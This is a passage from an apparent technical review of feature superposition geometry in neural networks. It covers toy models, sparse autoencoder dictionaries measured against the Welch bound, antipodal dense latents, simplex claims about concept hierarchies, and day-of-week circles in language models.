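A different loss can produce a different arrangement even when the architecture is unchanged. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) describes training Elhage and colleagues' architecture on 50 points from a circle or a line segment, with a loss based on how similar the points are. The network gave points more than a certain distance apart negative inner products, which the ReLU turned into zeros. Negative interference is again harmless, but here the task determines which features are opposite each other.

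Elhage and colleagues found that penalising the sum of the absolute values of h removes superposition from their toy models but raises reconstruction error. Training on adversarial inputs, perturbed to cause errors, also reduced superposition, but the perturbations had to be 80% as large as the input to eliminate it. Raising each error to the fourth power would make the loss grow more steeply with overlap, and Jermyn argues that a steeper loss favours spreading features through one large space.

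### A ReLU on the hidden layer

Many layers in real networks apply an activation function to each neuron. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with

h = ReLU(Wx), x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden ReLU acts on each axis separately, so rotating the weights now changes the output. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate their vectors by 45° to (1,1)/√2 and (−1,1)/√2. When only the second feature is active, with value 1, the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero and leaves h = (0, 1/√2). Both features are then read out as 1/2, even though their vectors are still perpendicular. Only reordering the neurons is certain to leave the output unchanged.

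Elhage and colleagues trained this model with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 models at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. With dense features, neurons tended to represent one feature each. As features became sparser, more neurons represented several, and some models had both kinds of neuron. Each feature typically used a particular set of neurons, and the best configuration stayed the same over ranges of sparsity. Marius Hobbhahn repeated these experiments and got identical findings.

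The antipodal pair, the most common figure in the original model, fails when the hidden layer has a ReLU. With one neuron and W = [1, −1], the second feature gives h = ReLU(−x₂) = 0, so the network loses it. A hidden bias of 1 would fix this, because h = 1 + x₁ − x₂ is never negative and the output biases can subtract the 1. Elhage and colleagues found that when the model had hidden biases, training made them positive, so the neurons behaved linearly. Without biases but with enough features, the model got the same effect by averaging over many features. They consider this a serious weakness of the model, because the hidden ReLU only makes the task harder.

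The hidden ReLU makes other arrangements possible. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so we can give each of ten features its own pair, with weights of 1/√2 on those two neurons and −1/√2 on the other three. When a feature is active alone, only its own two neurons stay on. Features that share one of those neurons then read as 0 and the rest read as negative, so the network reproduces the input without error. The Gram matrix is misleading here, because two features that share a neuron have an inner product of +1/2 but don't interfere when active alone. With six neurons, a similar scheme stores 20 features, while a linear hidden layer can hold only 12 without positive interference. These constructions don't show what the trained models learned, and they fail badly when several features are active at once.

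### Separate weights for storing and reading

In the models so far, feature i interferes with feature j as much as j interferes with i, at least before any hidden ReLU. Using separate weights for the input and output layers removes this symmetry. Elhage and colleagues did this in a network with a hidden ReLU that had to output |x_i| for inputs between −1 and 1. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

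With 100 features and 40 neurons, the network stored more features than it had neurons once the features were sparse enough. Some neurons had unequal weights. For example, a neuron might read two features from the input with weights 2 and −1/2 and write them to the output with weights 1/2 and 2. When the first feature is 1, this neuron adds 1 to that feature's output and 4 to the second's. When the second feature is −1, it adds 1 to that feature's output and 1/4 to the first's. Another neuron turns the large false output negative, and the output ReLU then sets it to zero.

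If the hidden layer is linear and the model uses separate weights to store and read features, the angles between the storing directions are meaningless, so we can study only the product of the two weight matrices. Shi and colleagues write this product as M = VᵀW to distinguish it from the Gram matrix WᵀW.

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed this product for interchangeable features, training models with up to 8,192 of them. In one example with 512 features and a density of 4.5%, the diagonal entries of M were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise with a mean near zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare this to the Gram matrix of a nearly centred equiangular tight frame, or of random vectors.

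The similarity has a mathematical reason. If we rescale M so that every diagonal entry is 1, its squared entries add up to at least n²/m, just like those of a Gram matrix. This holds even if M isn't symmetric, because the trace of any matrix is at most the sum of its singular values. The average variance of the interference on a feature is therefore at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

Cowsik and colleagues prove that M reaches this bound only if it is symmetric and its m nonzero eigenvalues are equal. M is then the Gram matrix of a tight frame of equal-length vectors, so separate weights can't lower the average interference further.

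They also built such a matrix by hand from a regular pattern of +1s and −1s, which looks like a woven rug when plotted. Its loss matched that of the trained models. In this regime, the loss depends only on the diagonal, the bias and the total amount of interference, not on the individual inner products. They show that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each output separately would improve the loss by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic terms.

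In small polytopes, each feature interferes with only a few others, but in the large models so many small terms contribute to each output that their sum is approximately Gaussian. The total interference doesn't explain this difference, because antipodal pairs also reach the bound when n = 2m. For sparse features, the pairs even have a lower loss than noise-like arrangements. Each feature in a pair has an expected error of p²/6, while Gaussian noise of the same variance leaves an error of about p²/3 or more because it limits how accurately an active feature can be read. If large models remain noise-like at this ratio, as the measurements suggest, training doesn't find a better arrangement that exists. Cowsik and colleagues claim optimality only among noise-like arrangements.

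### When features can be negative

Opposite directions are harmless in the ReLU output model only because its inputs are never negative. A feature that can also be negative uses both directions along its line, so it interferes with a feature placed opposite it. For example, suppose inputs range from −1 to 1 and the network should output the positive part of each. With W = [1, −1], an input of (−0.8, 0) gives h = −0.8, so the second output is 0.8 when it should be 0.

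When one feature is active, reproducing its positive part lowers the loss by 1/6 on average. An inner product of c with another feature raises the loss by c²/6, whether c is positive or negative, because the false output is positive for half of the inputs. An antipodal pair of unit vectors with zero biases therefore doesn't lower the loss. Shortening both vectors to length 0.71 lowers it, but only by as much as storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other.

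When inputs can be positive or negative, a negative bias can still make superposition worthwhile, but it has to remove interference from both signs, so every inner product between different features must be small in absolute value. In three dimensions, placing features along the six diagonals of the icosahedron, with a threshold of 1/√5, reduces the loss by as much as storing 4.97 features perfectly, compared with at most 3 for three antipodal pairs. Signed inputs therefore favour widely spaced lines, such as equiangular tight frames, over widely spaced points.

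| Model | Loss | Arrangement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output model | Squared error per feature | Pairs, triangles, pentagons and other small polytopes | Non-negative inputs and an output ReLU |
| Same architecture, similarity task | Error in similarity | Distant points get negative inner products | The distances in the task |
| Quadratic model, K > 3 | Squared error of one sum | One large tight frame, apart from ignored or fully represented features | Heavy tails, and a loss that ignores the sign of overlaps |
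| Quadratic model, K < 3 | Squared error of one sum | A whole dimension or nothing | Light tails |
| ReLU on the hidden layer | Squared error per feature | Each feature uses a set of neurons | An activation function that fixes the axes |
| Absolute value network | Squared error per feature | Unequal sharing of neurons, with inhibition | Separate weights and a hidden ReLU |
| Linear hidden layer, separate weights, many features | Squared error per feature | Equal diagonal entries and noise-like overlaps | Interference spread over many features |
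| ReLU output model with signed inputs (calculated) | Squared error on positive parts | Widely spaced lines | Inputs of both signs |

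## Do trained language models show such arrangements?

Unlike in a toy model, researchers have to estimate a language model's features before they can measure the angles between them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained on the language model's hidden vectors.

### What a sparse autoencoder measures

A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden vector x and computes

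f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f, known as latents, far outnumber the dimensions of x, and the activation function σ usually keeps them nonnegative. Training makes x̂ close to x while allowing only a few latents to be active at once. Each latent's column in W_dec is the direction it adds to x̂. Researchers treat these columns, together called a dictionary, as estimates of the network's feature directions.

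The estimates also depend on the autoencoder's objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the best dictionary must meet when the loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the latents. Suppose a network has one feature for dogs and another for Labradors. The Labrador feature is never active without the dog feature, and under Dorrell's conditions the best dictionary can't contain both unless their directions coincide. Instead, it has either several latents for narrower kinds of dog or a dog latent that stays off for Labradors. Dorrell tested the underlying condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents.

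Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has, and with enough of them, one of the best solutions gives every data point its own latent. The number of latents per dimension is therefore not a property of the language model. Good test scores also don't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

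### How evenly dictionaries spread their interference

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured how close released dictionaries come to the square of the Welch bound, (n−m)/(m(n−1)). No linear readout that returns each feature at full strength can have a lower mean squared interference than this.

For a given dictionary, we can find the best readout of each feature separately. It is the vector g that minimises the summed squares of g·W_j over all other features j, subject to g·W_i = 1. Including feature i itself, the sum is gᵀFg, where F is the frame operator. The minimum is at g = F⁻¹W_i/ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the leverage W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i, and the remaining interference is

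1/ℓ_i − 1

Averaging this over all features and dividing by the floor gives the ratio that Borobia and colleagues report:

R = m/(n(n−m)) × Σ (1/ℓ_i − 1)

The leverages always add up to m, so the sum is smallest when they all equal m/n, and R is then 1. How far a dictionary's R is above 1 therefore depends only on how unevenly it distributes leverage. A few features with very low leverage can dominate the sum.

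The first four rows of this table follow from the formula, and the rest are measurements by Borobia and colleagues.

| Vectors | R |
|---|---|
| Antipodal pairs only | 1 |
| Several identical copies of one set of perpendicular axes | 1 |
| Pentagon and antipodal pair in three dimensions | 1.018 |
| Triangle and antipodal pair in three dimensions | 1.05 |
| Random vectors, seven sets with the shapes of released matrices | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
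| Autoencoder dictionaries from a randomly initialised language model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| 40 released matrices from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Random vectors reach the floor almost exactly because, in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, chance alone makes their leverages nearly equal. Being close to the floor is therefore not evidence of a learned polytope. It also doesn't show that a dictionary is usable, because duplicated directions can reach the floor too, as they could for the token vectors in a language model's output layer.

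Features can form polytopes even when R is far from the floor. An exact triangle beside an exact antipodal pair has R = 1.05. Features that a toy model barely represents can raise R much further. If 60 features form unit-length antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions and another 340 have vectors of length 0.01, R is above 1,000. Borobia and colleagues removed this effect of length by rescaling all the columns of the released matrices to length 1.

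### The 40 released matrices

According to the paper's abstract, the 40 matrices are 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 MLP down-projections. The later description of the data also lists the down-projections of the language model LFM2.5-350M separately, so the passage that describes all 40 matrices as sparse autoencoders appears to be a mistake. A down-projection is part of the language model itself. Its columns are the directions that individual neurons add to the hidden vector, so for these 16 matrices n is the number of neurons, not the number of estimated features.

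All 40 matrices had a higher R than random vectors of the same shape. Layer 17 of Qwen3-8B had the highest R, while the last layer of the same model had an R of only 1.0178. R depended much more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Pythia-160m, increasing the number of latents per dimension from 5.3 to 85.3 raised R only from 1.067 to 1.073.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether autoencoder training itself causes the unevenness by comparing two sets of dictionaries released by EleutherAI, an AI research group. One set was trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy, with the same data and training recipe. In all ten pairs of layers, the dictionary from the trained model was further from the floor, so most of the excess must come from what the language model learned. The dictionaries from the random copy were still slightly above the random vectors,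 so autoencoder training may contribute a little. The comparison covers only one model.

Uneven leverage means that some directions are more crowded than others, as one would expect if related features cluster, but R doesn't show the cause. Like feature dimensionality, R doesn't depend on the sign of the overlaps. It also includes latents that are never active on real text, and these affect the leverage of all the others.

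Borobia and colleagues also looked at how many features can be active at once before a linear readout with a threshold is certain to fail for at least one feature. Each of the 40 matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random vectors of the same shape. This is a worst case, and they did not test whether the lower limit makes a dictionary less useful in practice.

### Squared error and the fourth power

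Researchers can't tell from released models which part of training produces a given geometry, so Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks. In the main experiment, each network had twice as many features as dimensions, and they compared networks trained on the squared error with networks trained on the fourth power of the error.

| Dimensions | R, squared error | R, fourth power | R, random vectors |
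|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

The large values come from differences in vector length. Under squared error, some features had much shorter vectors than the rest, so their leverage was very low. These ratios therefore can't be compared with those of the released matrices.

The difference affects how well features can be read out. With 400 dimensions, networks trained on the fourth power of the error allowed a linear test for every feature when up to about ten features were active. The limit was about eight for random vectors and only one for networks trained on squared error. Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes one large error much more than several small ones, which presumably discourages a network from neglecting any feature.

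Training both the feature directions and the readout improved on random vectors, but training the readout alone did not. The relative improvement shrank as the networks grew, from 42% at 50 dimensions to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the decline reflected a real limit or resulted from giving every network the same number of training steps.

Elhage and colleagues' polytopes form under squared error, in networks that ignore many features completely. The networks trained on the fourth power of the error had almost perfectly even leverage, but we can't tell from this whether their features formed small groups, one large tight frame or something close to a random arrangement.

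### Opposite pairs in language models

The antipodal pair is the easiest arrangement to look for, because two opposite vectors are easy to recognize in any number of dimensions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports such pairs among the most frequently active latents for GPT-2 small. The less active latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable. The paper suggests that it appears because training failed to find the best solution, and that it serves to cancel unwanted activity in the other latent.

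In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these pairs systematically, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. Each latent has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it back. For every pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine between the encoder vectors by the cosine between the decoder vectors. A latent's antipodality score is its highest product with any other latent. Two exactly opposite latents score 1, because both cosines are -1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no duplicates.

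Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for GPT-2, for other layers of Gemma and for two types of autoencoder. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma's hidden vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of sparser latents didn't have this effect, so the dense signals come from the language model.

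A model needs many of these signals on nearly every token. Some latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are mixtures of sparse features.

A line in the hidden space is enough to store such a quantity. Dorrell calculated that the best autoencoder for data on a line needs at most two latents, which point in opposite directions. If the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, its bias is at the median. One latent then represents the values above the median and the other the values below it, so neither is active more than half of the time. If more than half of the data share the lowest value, the median is that value and one latent is enough.

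This agrees with the observed latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Dorrell also reports that the pairs disappear in autoencoders whose latents can be negative. The language model therefore seems to store one frequently active quantity along a line, and the autoencoder splits it into two latents. In the toy model, by contrast, two different sparse features share a line because the model has fewer dimensions than features.

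In Sun and colleagues' data, latents that were active more often tended to have higher antipodality scores, so sparse latents were less likely to have an opposite. This is evidence against the kind of opposite pairs seen in toy models, since a standard autoencoder can learn both directions of a sparse, mutually exclusive pair in artificial data. The evidence is mild because autoencoders also split and blend features.

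### Simplexes of animals, and of random words

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024) reports simplexes in Google's Gemma model. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. According to the paper, the alternatives within a category, such as kinds of animal, form the corners of a simplex. The step from a broad concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broad concept's vector, so larger hierarchies form polytopes built from simplexes. A later version of the paper adds LLaMA-3 and describes the categories as polytopes.

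These perpendicular parts resemble the tegum products of the toy model, but the test is easy to pass. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and in high dimensions four random points form a nearly regular one. The cosine between two random unit vectors in 2,000 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in size, so four of them are almost perpendicular. Subtracting their average then has the same effect as it does on perpendicular class means in a classifier.

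Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They repeated the analysis with meaningless categories of random words and again got simplexes. They also replaced the model's output vectors with random ones. Park and colleagues' method first whitens the token vectors, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the random vectors showed the same right angles and polytopes as the trained ones.

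The simplexes may still differ in size even if their shapes don't. In a comment on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, a reader who repeated the test with random tokens also got simplexes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is a single informal replication, and it supports the claim that the model represents animal categories more than the claim that their shape is special.

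Even a genuine simplex could have a cause other than superposition. A language model chooses the next token much as a classifier chooses a class, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work that extends neural collapse to next-token prediction and finds a similar geometry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead attributes the hierarchical structure to how often words occur together.

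Some small shapes can be explained by the meanings of the features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues found parallelograms and trapezoids among autoencoder features, similar to the parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" when the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The shapes became much clearer when Li and colleagues removed directions for unrelated properties such as word length. These parallelograms would not be expected in the toy model, because its features are interchangeable and its data contain no such relationships.

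### Circles, curves and Mendel's argument

The best-known geometric arrangement in a language model is the circle formed by the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the representations of the seven days lie on this circle in order, and that those of the twelve months also form a circle. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Gurnee and colleagues in which some quantities vary along curved manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces) in the hidden space.

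Seven days equally spaced around a circle would form a regular heptagon, but packing probably doesn't explain this arrangement. Neighbouring corners of a heptagon have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which causes a lot of positive interference. If the days were mutually exclusive features with no other relationship, four dimensions could hold all seven without positive interference, and a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Packing also doesn't explain why Tuesday is next to Wednesday.

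Jake Mendel's essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* builds a broader argument on the order of the days. Suppose autoencoders gave us a complete list of features, each accurately described. Someone could then build a substitute hidden space with the same features active on the same inputs, but with their directions placed in any nearly perpendicular arrangement. If superposition explained everything important, the substitute would work as well as the original. Mendel expects it wouldn't, because the positions of the features carry information that the model uses.

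Mendel offers two other pieces of evidence. Flattened maps of feature directions show rich structure, but they should look random if the positions were arbitrary. When a larger dictionary splits a feature into several narrower ones, the directions of the narrower features are related to their meanings. He suspects that researchers found the circles first only because two-dimensional figures are easy to see.

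He also questions whether autoencoder features are the right units. In his example, distance in a space reflects difference in meaning, so sentences about blue things form one cluster, sentences about boats form another, and sentences about blue boats lie close to both. An autoencoder could find both clusters, but they would result from how the space is organised rather than being the parts it is made of. Mendel therefore considers whether each figure needs a separate explanation, or whether a theory should supplement superposition or replace it. He says he is decently confident that the argument points in the right direction.

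The main reply is Prieto and colleagues' toy model of words, in which correlations arrange superposed features in circles and clusters. Shi and colleagues note that these arrangements resemble structures found in language models. Meaningful geometry is therefore compatible with superposition, as long as the theory includes the statistics of the data.

This reply doesn't fully answer Mendel. He considers the possibility that correlations determine all the structure that matters, but doubts that a huge table of correlations would count as understanding. Correlations also don't explain the circles in Prieto and colleagues' modular addition network, which come from the calculation itself.

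Dorrell's results weaken Mendel's evidence from splitting. The best dictionary has to break up hierarchical features, and larger dictionaries split them more finely, so we can learn little from the splitting about how the language model organises its features. Dorrell's results don't explain the order of the days or the map of related meanings, though. Shi and colleagues conclude that circles and curves limit the idea that every feature is a single direction, but they don't show how common these alternatives are.
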